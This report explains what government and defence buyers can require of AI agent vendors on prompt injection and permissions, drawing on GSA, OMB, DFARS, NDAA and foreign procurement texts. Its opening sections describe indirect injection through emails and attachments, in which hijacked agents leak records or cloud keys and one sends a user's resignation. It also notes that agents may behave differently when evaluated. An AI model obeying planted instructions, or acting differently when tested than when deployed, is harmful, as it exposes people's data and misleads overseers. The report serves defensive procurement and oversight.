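# What public-sector and defence buyers can require of AI agent vendors on prompt injection and permissions

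## Why do AI agents need assurances that ordinary software does not?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it call tools and take actions over several steps. A chatbot returns text, while an agent can also search a records system, send an email, edit a file or run a program. Public bodies and armed forces are now buying agents, often for staff who already use simpler AI tools every day. *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, a Help Net Security article on a report by the Center for Internet Security, cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories. In that survey, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The figure covers every kind of generative AI, so it doesn't measure how many offices run agents.

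Agents need the same assurances as any other software. In its January 2026 notice, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the US standards agency NIST named faulty authentication and memory management as weaknesses that agents share with other programs. It asked for comment on a different set of risks, which arise when a model's output controls other software, including the risk that the model may read hostile data.

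### One email through the agent

Suppose a public office that handles benefit applications buys an agent to read incoming email and attachments, look up case records, draft replies and update files. Its IT team uses the same agent to fix code. A resident emails to ask why her payment is late and attaches a letter.

The model reaches the mailbox only through the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and applies limits. When the email arrives, the harness builds one long text, called the context, and passes it to the model. The context contains the vendor's standing instructions, the office's own rules, a description of each available tool, the sender's address, the subject line, the body of the email and the text of the attached letter.

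The model returns more text. If things go well, that text names a tool and the details the tool needs, such as the reference number of a case to look up. Nothing has happened in the case system yet, because the model cannot act on it directly. The harness reads the request, applies whatever checks its developers built in, and runs the lookup under an account that the office created for the agent. It then adds the resident's record to the context and calls the model again. The second round may produce a draft reply and the third a request to update the file. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

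Every action therefore passes through the harness, which is why the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, treats it as a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement. But after the first lookup, the context holds both a confidential record and text from a member of the public whom nobody in the office has vetted.

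Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it into the agent's own input (direct injection) or place it in content the agent reads while working (indirect injection). Indirect injection is the greater worry for an office with a public email address. For example, the attacker puts instructions in an attachment, perhaps where a human reader would not notice them. The harness extracts the text and adds it to the context. The model returns a tool request that serves the attacker, and the harness runs it because it looks like any other request. An outgoing reply can then carry someone else's record to the attacker. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), a comment to NIST from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, stresses that an attacker can do this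 with a document or an email from outside, without access to government systems.

Researchers have demonstrated several versions of this path. In the Morris II demonstration, which Help Net Security describes, a hostile email containing instructions entered the database that an AI email assistant drew on. The assistant then wrote emails containing the same instructions and sensitive information, so the attack could spread from one mailbox to the next. In another demonstration, which resembles the work of the office's IT team, a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions and sent pieces of code and a cloud access key to an outside address. The product's default settings allowed this.

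The office's agent is vulnerable because it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum uses practitioners' term for this combination, the "lethal trifecta". Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that neither the buyer nor the authorised user wrote or vetted. Removing any one of the three would block the theft of records by email. But the office bought the agent to read letters from the public, consult case files and write back, so it cannot remove any of them entirely without giving up part of the job.

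### Why the model has no reliable internal boundary

Software engineers have faced a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites send what a visitor types into a form to a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If the program pastes the visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

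Prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, according to David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he argues that comparing the two is dangerous because a database distinguishes instructions from data and a language model does not. A model processes its context as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. The vendor's rules and a stranger's attachment are both part of that series. Developers can train a model to give priority to the rules, mark the attachment as data, or scan it for signs of an attack, but David C describes all these methods as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain.

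The supplier of a web form can state that every database query is parameterised, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code. If it is true, the form is protected against SQL injection. A vendor cannot make an equivalent statement about an AI model. It may truthfully say that it trained the model to resist prompt injection and that it filters incoming text, but malicious instructions in an attachment may still get through. Some newer designs do give firm guarantees, but only because ordinary code outside the model decides what the agent may do.

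David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security writing, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix the classical kind. He argues that when the deputy is a language model, they can only make the attack less likely and limit the harm, which at worst is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and that buyers should beware of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection. On this view, a vendor's promise of immunity gives the buyer a reason to doubt its other statements.

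OpenAI, which sells agents, made a similar admission the same month. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its own browser agent. In one demonstration, the attacker placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while doing the task and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI had by then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, but it still wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees (guarantees that hold every time) challenging. The statement carries some weight because OpenAI had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

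Neither body appears to have changed its position since, and OpenAI went further in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026). It reported that the most effective attacks had come to resemble the manipulation of people, and that filters placed in front of an agent do not usually catch well-developed attacks. It compared the agent to a customer service employee whose employer caps the refunds they can issue, because some customers are expected to deceive them. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person, but adds that relying on such a model will not always be feasible or affordable.

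The NCSC joined agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand in writing the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May. The agencies recommend checks on everything that enters an agent, but claim only that such checks can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post from the end of July, gives the clearest sign of progress. It says that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Newer models do fall for fewer attacks in tests, and a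 buyer should give credit for that, but a lower rate does not mean that prompt injection is no longer possible.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much of this is new. The five nations' agencies hold that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, and that organisations should secure them within their existing cyber security frameworks. Siskind and colleagues also want to build on the existing US frameworks, but they object that these were designed for deterministic software, which only executes predefined instructions, whereas an agent chooses its next step as it goes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also acknowledge this difficulty, warning that an agent may take different actions in response to prompts that look identical. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both leave room for ordinary assurances about the accounts, network limits and logs around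 the model, which are ordinary security engineering, even though nobody can verify the model itself in the ordinary way.

Siskind and colleagues also claim that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone gave the agent permission to do something it should never have been allowed to do. They give no count of incidents to support "most". The idea is still a sound guide to purchasing, because a buyer can write limits on an agent's authority into a contract, but not the model's good judgement.

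### What an attestation is

An attestation is a vendor's signed statement that a claim about its product or practice is true. Its value depends on how precise the claim is and on what the vendor stands to lose if it is false. Buyers can easily confuse attestations with other kinds of evidence. The differences are easier to see with one example claim, that the office's agent cannot send an email until a clerk has approved it.

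In an attestation, the vendor signs a statement, for example that its agent does not send emails without approval. A test result records how many times someone tried to make a particular version of the agent send an email without approval, and what happened. The result may not hold for the next attack or the next version. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during evaluation. In an audit, an outside examiner compares the vendor's evidence, such as code, settings and a sample of logs, with a stated requirement and reports whether they match.

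Remote attestation differs from an ordinary attestation in that hardware produces a cryptographic proof of which code is running. A chip in the server measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the hardware protects. The office, or someone acting for it, compares the measurement with the value for the version it expects. A match shows that the approved harness is running. It does not show whether that harness contains a sound approval step or whether a cleverly written attachment can mislead the model.

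### Who controls the model, the harness and the permissions

A vendor can give assurances only about what it controls, and the company that signs the contract may control very little. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties whose services the agent interacts with, and users. The five nations' agencies give separate advice for developers, vendors and operators. A buyer will find it more useful to ask who does what in the supply chain. The agent might reach the office as follows.

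| Party | What it does | What it controls | What it can attest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | The model's training and versions | How it trained and tested the model against injection |
| Host | Runs the model on its servers | The machines, their network and the version they load | Which version is running and who can reach the data stored there |
| Integrator | Builds the harness and connects the tools | What enters the context and which checks precede a tool call | How the harness treats untrusted content, checks actions and keeps logs |
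| Seller | Holds the contract with the office | Often nothing technical | Its own conduct, and that it has obtained statements from the others |

One company may fill all four roles, as when a model developer sells its own finished agent directly. In other purchases, four separate firms fill them, and a reseller's signed statement about the model's training gives the buyer little assurance unless the developer also vouches for it. Other suppliers may provide individual tools. Tool output goes straight into the model's context, so a compromised tool can deliver an injection, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

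Permissions do not fit neatly into any row, because the office shares control of them. The integrator decides which limits the harness can enforce, and the office decides what the agent's account may read and change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a fictional procurement department that, to avoid friction, gives its agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. The vendor might truthfully have attested that its harness checks each action against the account's permissions, but the attacker's actions would still have passed because the department had granted the access those actions required.

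The office should ask the vendor about four things. The first is input isolation, meaning whether words in the attachment to the resident's email can influence which actions the agent takes or where data goes. The second is metadata, because the attachment's file name, the email's headers and the tool descriptions can also reach the model, and an attacker may have written any of them. The third is the authorisation of actions, meaning what the harness checks after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs, and when a clerk has to approve. The fourth is the access of the IT team's agent, which works close to the CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and releases the office's software. That pipeline often holds powerful credentials, so the office has to ask which of them the agent can use and where its access to the pipeline ends.

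## What can civilian public buyers already put in a contract?

A public buyer may ask for any lawful term the vendor will accept, so the office could draft its own clauses on isolation, metadata, authorisation and pipeline access. More often, it will start from a central purchasing body's standard terms, because vendors already know them and the office does not have to justify each one itself.

The newest standard terms for language models come from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts through which federal agencies buy commercial products. On 28 September 2026, GSA issued clause 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", through a class deviation, which is a standing departure from an agency's own published regulations. GSA added the clause to *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memorandum it uses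 to track such deviations. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explained that a deviation is effectively policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule.

The clause took effect on 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it applies to new GSA solicitations from that date and the resulting contracts, and contracting officers may also add it to earlier solicitations and existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of long-term contracts with commercial suppliers, on 6 November in an update called Refresh 34. A formal rulemaking with public comment is to follow, but GSA had given no dates for it when the clause came out. An office that signed its contract in the summer therefore has to ask its contracting officer whether the contract includes the clause. Since the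 later rule may differ, the office would do well to copy the provisions it depends on into its own statement of work.

### When the clause covers an agent

The clause applies when the government buys a system in which the language model is a "material feature" and Government Data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, lists agentic systems among the products in scope, along with chatbots and document tools. If the office is a federal body buying through GSA, its agent meets both conditions, because the model is what the office is paying for and staff feed it letters and case records. The IT team's use of the agent probably qualifies too, since the team would be submitting the office's own code.

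Even when the clause is in the contract, it does not apply where the model is incidental to the product, or where the contractor uses a model only in internal systems that the government neither buys nor accesses. The second exception would probably cover a coding agent that the vendor's engineers use to write and release the harness. An attacker who manipulated that agent could alter the product before it reached the office. The June draft applied more widely, whenever a language model would process Government Data, according to a comparison of the drafts on the legal news site Mondaq (2026). But it would also have excluded a coding agent that never processes the office's data.

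It is less clear how much of the harness the clause covers. Wiley Rein's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the June draft defined a language model to include the environment in which it is deployed. On that reading, the duties would apply to the software that runs the tool calls, where most of the useful controls are. The office can easily settle the point by having the vendor confirm in writing that every duty on "the LLM" also covers the harness and its tools.

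### Human oversight and the record of steps

Two of the clause's provisions cover what an agent does, not only the data it holds. The first, which MeriTalk quotes, requires the system to come with "commercially reasonable means to implement" human supervision. In the use case the contract describes, staff must also be able to step in and trace what the system did.

This wording gives the office a basis for asking that a clerk approve outgoing emails, but it doesn't require approval of any particular action. "Means to implement" suggests that the vendor supplies the controls and the office decides whether to switch them on. "Commercially reasonable" lets the vendor argue that a control costs too much. The reference to the use case helps the buyer more, because the buyer writes that description. If the contract describes an agent that "assists with correspondence", almost any level of oversight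 might be enough. If it describes an agent that drafts replies for a clerk to approve and can't change a payment record without a second person's consent, a vendor whose harness has no approval step will struggle to claim that it has met the duty.

The second provision requires the vendor to make available a summary of the steps the system records when it carries out intermediate processing, such as reasoning, retrieval or agentic steps. The summary must appear in the user interface, where there is one, and through a documented application programming interface (API), so that the office's own software can collect it. The same API must give access to an administrative audit trail. In the case of the resident's late payment, the office could then see that the agent read the email, opened her file, searched for a second file (the warning sign) and drafted a reply.

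MeriTalk notes that the duty covers a summary of recorded steps, not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. That limit is sensible, since a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted. The bigger problem for a buyer is that a harness that logs only the start and end of a task has few recorded steps to summarise. The office should therefore list the events that the harness must record, including at least each tool call, its arguments, its result and the identity of anyone who approved it.

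The oversight duty stayed in the clause through three versions. It was already in the March draft, and the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) praised it and urged GSA to make oversight mechanisms "accessible" and "well-resourced". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal suppliers, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) in August, in which integrators objected that they cannot compel a model developer to disclose intermediate steps. This objection is strong for steps inside the model or on the developer's servers, but much weaker for tool calls, because the integrator's own harness receives and runs them.

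### Notice, testing and suspension

An agent that the office tested in January may run on a different model by June. The clause addresses this with notice periods, which The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and Will describe. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the office.

| Event | Deadline for the vendor | Possible case at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days before the change | The vendor moves the agent to another developer's model |
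| A model provider retires a model | 5 business days after the provider's notice | The model that the office tested is about to disappear |
| A change that materially weakens guardrails or performance | 7 calendar days | An update lets the agent send routine replies without a clerk |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after actual knowledge | The vendor learns that a subcontractor trained a model on case records |
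| Incident that may affect Government Data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | An attachment makes the agent email out a resident's record |

These deadlines are odd from a security point of view, because the office gets a month's warning of a new model but may learn of a weakened guardrail only after the agent has run with it for up to a week. An office that relies on an approval step could ask for prior notice of any change to that step and the right to refuse it.

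GSA also narrowed the trigger for incident reports between June and September. The June draft covered any incident affecting a contractor or third party that handled Government Data. The final clause covers incidents affecting a language model used on the contract that may harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. An injection that sends out a case record affects confidentiality, and one that alters a file affects integrity. An injection that the harness blocks probably triggers no report, though the office would want to know about the attempt. The vendor can also meet the duty with reports it already files under other federal rules, including those of FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use. Those reports must contain substantially the same information, and the contracting officer must receive them at the same time.

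The clause also gives the government the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include resistance to prompt injection. But the office would learn little from testing the model alone, because the danger depends on the tools and permissions around it. The office should ask for a test copy of the whole agent, connected to invented case records.

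The government may also suspend use of the model at any time, so the office can stop the agent when it only suspects an attack. This gives the buyer more power than the June draft did, under which a suspension lasted only until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed the performance problem.

Documentation may be harder to obtain. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the June draft added a trade secret exception to the contractor's documentation duties. A vendor might use such an exception to withhold its injection filter's rules, with some justification, since attackers could exploit them. It would have a weaker case for withholding a list of the tools the agent can call and the checks that run before each call.

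### Which suppliers the clause reaches

The seller may not have built the model or the harness, so the clause relies partly on flow-down, which requires the main contractor to pass contract terms on to its subcontractors.

The June draft defined four supply-chain roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and gave each its own companion clause, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final clause drops the definitions. Its requirements now flow down to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the AI, to the extent that it handles Government Data. The chip maker Nvidia had argued for this approach during the consultation, writing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

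For the office, this means the flow-down covers the host, because residents' records pass through its servers, and any integrator whose harness processes them. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download may never handle the records, in which case the flow-down would not bind it. Yet only the developer knows how it trained the model to resist injection. The June structure had a separate clause for developers, which would have given buyers a more direct route to that information. Under the final text, the office has to ask the seller to get a statement from the developer, or do without one. According to Mondaq's comparison, the final clause still refers to the four roles in places without defining them, and it is unclear whether GSA will issue new companion clauses.

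The main contractor must also use "best efforts" to carry out due diligence on these subcontractors. It can show compliance through its flow-down terms, its records of that diligence and subcontractor attestations. The Legal 500 adds existing assurance material, such as audits and FedRAMP documents. The clause therefore already provides for attestations, but they only have to show that a subcontractor can handle Government Data properly. A host could truthfully attest that it encrypts the records, keeps them apart from other customers' data and does not train on them, even while a hostile attachment was directing the agent to send a record to a stranger.

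According to Wiley Rein, the contractor must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the system is configured and deployed. The office sets the permissions of the agent's account, so it can reasonably ask under this duty for a recommended minimum set of permissions and a warning about any setting that lets the agent act without approval.

### What the clause leaves to the buyer

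The accounts by Will, MeriTalk and The Legal 500 describe the clause's duties in some detail, but none mentions prompt injection, a check on individual tool calls or a limit on an agent's access to a build pipeline. A buyer should look for such terms in the clause before signing, but should expect to have to write them.

The general duties offer some protection. The contractor must protect Government Data from unauthorised access and disclosure, and may generally store it in or send it to only agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services. An agent that emails a case file to an attacker violates the intent of both rules and perhaps their wording. The clause also overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreements, which should make it harder for the vendor to use those terms to avoid its duties. But these duties specify an outcome and leave the method to the vendor, so they help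 the office most after a record has been disclosed.

They also leave room for argument about who was at fault. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to private contracts, names prompt injection as a threat to agents and says it is unsettled whether an agent's harmful act counts as a security incident, a product defect or an inherent limit of the technology. A vendor facing a claim would prefer the last description. The contract can reduce the doubt by defining a security incident to include any tool call the agent made because of instructions in untrusted content, whether or not the model worked as designed.

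Vendors often say they cannot promise anything about a model they don't own. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* says a provider may fairly refuse to guarantee how a model behaves and offer a narrower promise backed by testing, oversight and remedies. But the provider does control how it protects the customer's data, what the agents may do and what record they leave. The article compares the dispute with the early years of cloud computing, when providers said they were no more to blame for a failure at a large cloud company than for a power cut. Customers answered that the provider had chosen that company and built its service on it, and over time the two sides settled on shared responsibility.

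That division suits the office, which can ask the vendor to promise that the harness will block email to any address outside the case file, whatever the model returns. Federal rules for buying commercial products favour terms close to normal commercial practice, so such requests will be easier to defend as private customers start making them too.

### What the White House memoranda allow

The GSA clause builds on policies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies manage and buy technology. Four OMB memoranda are relevant.

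The first, M-22-18 of September 2022, required agencies to obtain a signed attestation, before using most new software, that the producer followed secure development practices set out by NIST. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later issued a common form, which the producer's chief executive or a delegate signs. The signatory attests, among other things, that the company separates and protects its build environments, requires multi-factor authentication, encrypts credentials, tracks where its code and components come from, and checks for vulnerabilities.

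OMB ended the requirement in January 2026 with M-26-05. It criticised the old system as burdensome and as putting compliance ahead of real security, and it left each agency to decide what assurance it needs based on its own risk assessment. Agencies may still use the form, and may also write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components). The office can therefore still ask its vendor to sign, but it can no longer argue that the vendor has to sign for every federal customer anyway.

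The form is worth asking for, but it covers how the vendor built the harness, including the security of the vendor's own pipeline, and not what the finished harness does with a hostile email or attachment. A vendor could follow every listed practice and still ship an agent that sends email on a stranger's instructions. The form is slightly more useful to the IT team, because a buyer might extend its kind of statement about build environments and credentials to agents.

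M-26-04, from December 2025, applies specifically to large language models. It carries out an executive order that tells agencies to buy only models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. To judge whether a model meets them, agencies are to request basic documents, including the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of how a developer built and tested the product) and material for users. If they need more, they may ask about training, evaluations, the controls available to the customer and third-party changes to the model. GSA's clause keeps part of this. Contractors must still, on request, supply documentation and testing methods tied to the principles, according to FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*, a report on reactions to the final text.

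These documents are not primarily about security, but they can help the office assess it. A system card may report how often test attacks succeeded, and an account of third-party changes may show who last altered the agent's instructions. The memorandum also advises agencies not to require vendors to disclose model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine a model's output. The office loses little by this, because nobody can tell from the weights whether a model will obey instructions in a hostile letter, and the weights contain no information about the agent's permissions.

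M-25-22, issued in April 2025, is the broadest of the four and governs how agencies buy AI. It directs them to secure terms on data ownership and portability, to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to keep the ability to test and monitor a system throughout the contract. It also links purchases to a companion memorandum, M-25-21, which requires testing before use, continuing monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. An agent that influences decisions on benefits could fall into that category, which would give the office a stronger reason than the GSA clause alone to insist on approval by a clerk. Neither memorandum specifies how to control individual tool calls.

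### The European, Australian and British texts

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI procurement come from a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission. The 2025 edition has a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. Using the clauses is voluntary, but they bind the supplier like any other term once both sides sign a contract with them attached.

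The full version follows the AI Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use or output, such as inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection easily fits that description, although the passage was drafted with older attacks on image and text classifiers in mind. The clauses leave annexes for the parties to complete on matters such as oversight and security measures. Because the clauses don't set a rule for each action an agent takes, the office could use the annexes to list which tool calls need a clerk's approval. An agent that helps to decide who receives a benefit may well be high-risk, but if an agent only drafts acknowledgements, it may not be, and the buyer then has to choose the full version deliberately.

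Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes optional AI model clauses that federal buyers can adapt and add to their contracts. The clauses distinguish between AI that an agency buys and AI that a seller uses while providing a service. They require sellers to disclose the second kind and get the buyer's approval, whereas the GSA clause largely does not cover vendors' own use of AI. An Australian buyer could use this requirement to ask whether a vendor maintains its product with a coding agent, and approve this only if that agent's access is limited. The clauses cover AI systems generally, so a buyer that runs an agent itself still has to specify which of the agent's actions need permission.

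The UK has focused more on guidance than on standard clauses. The Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) discusses prompt injection as a security risk and asks public bodies to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, a principle that also suits an agent's actions. A procurement policy note, PPN 017, gives central government buyers optional questions to ask bidders about whether they used AI to write the bid and whether they will use it to deliver the service. Neither document binds a vendor, so if a bidder answers that its agent cannot send a letter without a clerk's approval, the buyer can enforce that answer only by writing it into the contract.

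## What more can defence buyers demand?

A defence ministry, like the civilian office, can enforce a vendor's answers only once they are in the contract, but it has more power over its suppliers. They must already meet cybersecurity rules that most civilian suppliers never face, and the ministry often runs the network the agent will use and can shut a supplier out of its systems. Suppose an army pay office buys the same agent to answer soldiers' emails and correct their pay records, while its IT team uses it to fix code.

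In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted an AI strategy. The strategy includes a project for "rapid and secure AI agent design and deployment", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

### Security rules for the contractor's own systems

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) adds the US Defense Department's own requirements to the general federal purchasing rules. Its clause 252.204-7012 requires a contractor that holds sensitive defence information to protect its networks, report a cyber incident within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. If a hostile email made an agent leak pay records from the vendor's servers, the department could examine the evidence itself instead of relying on the vendor's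 account.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds assessments to these duties. The department has been able to put CMMC requirements into contracts since 10 November 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Finally, The CMMC Final Rule* (2025) sets out the three CMMC levels.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information (non-public information about a contract) | 17 | The contractor, every year |
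| 2 | Controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret) | 110 | The contractor every year, or a certified outside assessor every three years |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information that the department considers high-value | The same 110 and 24 more | The department, every three years |

Soldiers' pay records would probably count as controlled unclassified information, so a vendor that stores them would need CMMC Level 2. CMMC requires both an assessment and the contractor's affirmation that it complies. The pay office has better reason to believe that affirmation when an outsider carries out the assessment.

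But the certificate covers the contractor's network, not the product. Its requirements come from a NIST standard on matters such as who may log in, what they may reach and what the logs record. The standard extends access limits to software acting for a user, so an assessor could reasonably ask about an agent the vendor's engineers use. But no assessor will send a hostile attachment to the agent the vendor sells. If the product runs entirely on the army's servers, the vendor may also hold no sensitive data and so may need only a low level of certification. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt. The pay office should therefore ask whether the certificate covers the systems the vendor uses to build and update the harness.

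### What Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, and two of its sections deal with the security of AI systems.

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, the policy must address "adversarial prompt injection", jailbreaks, data leakage, model tampering and supply chain attacks. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026. The report had to consider what commercial products for controlling AI access and behaviour at runtime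 could do for the department. Such controls would include the kind of checks a harness applies.

All these duties fall on the department, so a vendor cannot breach section 1512. A contracting officer can still cite it as a reason to ask about prompt injection.

Section 1513 is the provision that would bind vendors. It requires a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI that the department acquires, and requires the Secretary to amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow it. As far as feasible, the framework must extend existing schemes such as CMMC. The section covers data poisoning, insider threats and "adversarial tampering" but does not mention prompt injection (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). A vendor could argue that emailing a hostile attachment is not tampering, because it leaves the model and the harness unchanged. Because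 the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, the department can settle the point by naming prompt injection in it.

The section's broad definitions include an AI system's source code, weights and training data, and the software used to evaluate it, so it is easier to argue here than under the GSA clause that the harness is covered. They apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department. A model developer that sells only to an integrator has no such agreement, so the duties would bind it only if the new DFARS text includes a flow-down clause.

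Congress set no deadline for the framework. It asked only for a progress update, also due by 16 June 2026, and told the Secretary to weigh the security benefit against the drawbacks of slowing down AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this instruction with the January strategy memo, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They expect the department to favour speed when it writes the framework.

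They also describe section 1533, which separately requires the department to create a standard way of assessing AI models. The department has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to apply it to its major AI systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year. Because the threshold is based on the number of users, it could exclude an agent used by forty pay clerks even if that agent had access to every soldier's bank details.

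### What the department has published since

As of mid-November 2026, neither the section 1512 policy nor the section 1513 framework appears to be public, though the department may have completed one or both internally. A buyer who wants to cite a published text has to use a narrower one.

The most useful document for defence buyers is DoWI 8430.01, a software instruction that the Department of War (2026) put into effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it bars staff from entering non-public code or documents into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's systems. For proprietary software, the vendor of an approved service must guarantee by contract that it will not share the department's data and prompts or use them to train outside models. The department must also be able to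 audit and monitor use. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for security or safety.

The pay office's IT team can copy most of this into its contract. But the instruction's review rules take effect after the agent has written the code, so they do not limit what the agent can do with a password it finds while working.

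The instruction also requires developers of approved services to follow the Department of Defense's AI cybersecurity tailoring guide, which has tables of security priorities for an AI system's infrastructure and its model. A buyer could ask the vendor to complete these tables for the agent, and should insist on separate answers for the harness because it is neither the model nor the servers.

In October the department also issued standard contract language for language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the language applies the White House's "unbiased AI" principles and gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. The pay office therefore has standard wording to cover biased replies, but apparently none to cover an agent that follows instructions in an attachment.

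### The fiscal 2027 bills

The next NDAA may cover agents in more detail, but it is not yet law. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing a final text among Congress's remaining tasks.

The Senate committee's bill would have the department set up a department-wide "ecosystem" for deploying agentic AI, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes a proposed DFARS change, apparently from the same bill, that would stop vendors from training commercial models on government data. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a programme for reporting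 and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for bringing new models into use quickly. The incident programme could help buyers most, because a pay office might learn from it that an agent it also uses had misbehaved at a naval depot.

A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would create something close to a recurring attestation. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to contractors with at least $100 million in defence AI contracts that either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. They would report their measures on access control, insider threats and model tampering, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. Two senators introduced the bill on 29 September, and it has not advanced beyond committee. It covers the security of the supplier and its models, so a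 vendor could comply without reporting how its agent handles prompt injection, such as malicious instructions in an email.

### British, NATO and Australian texts

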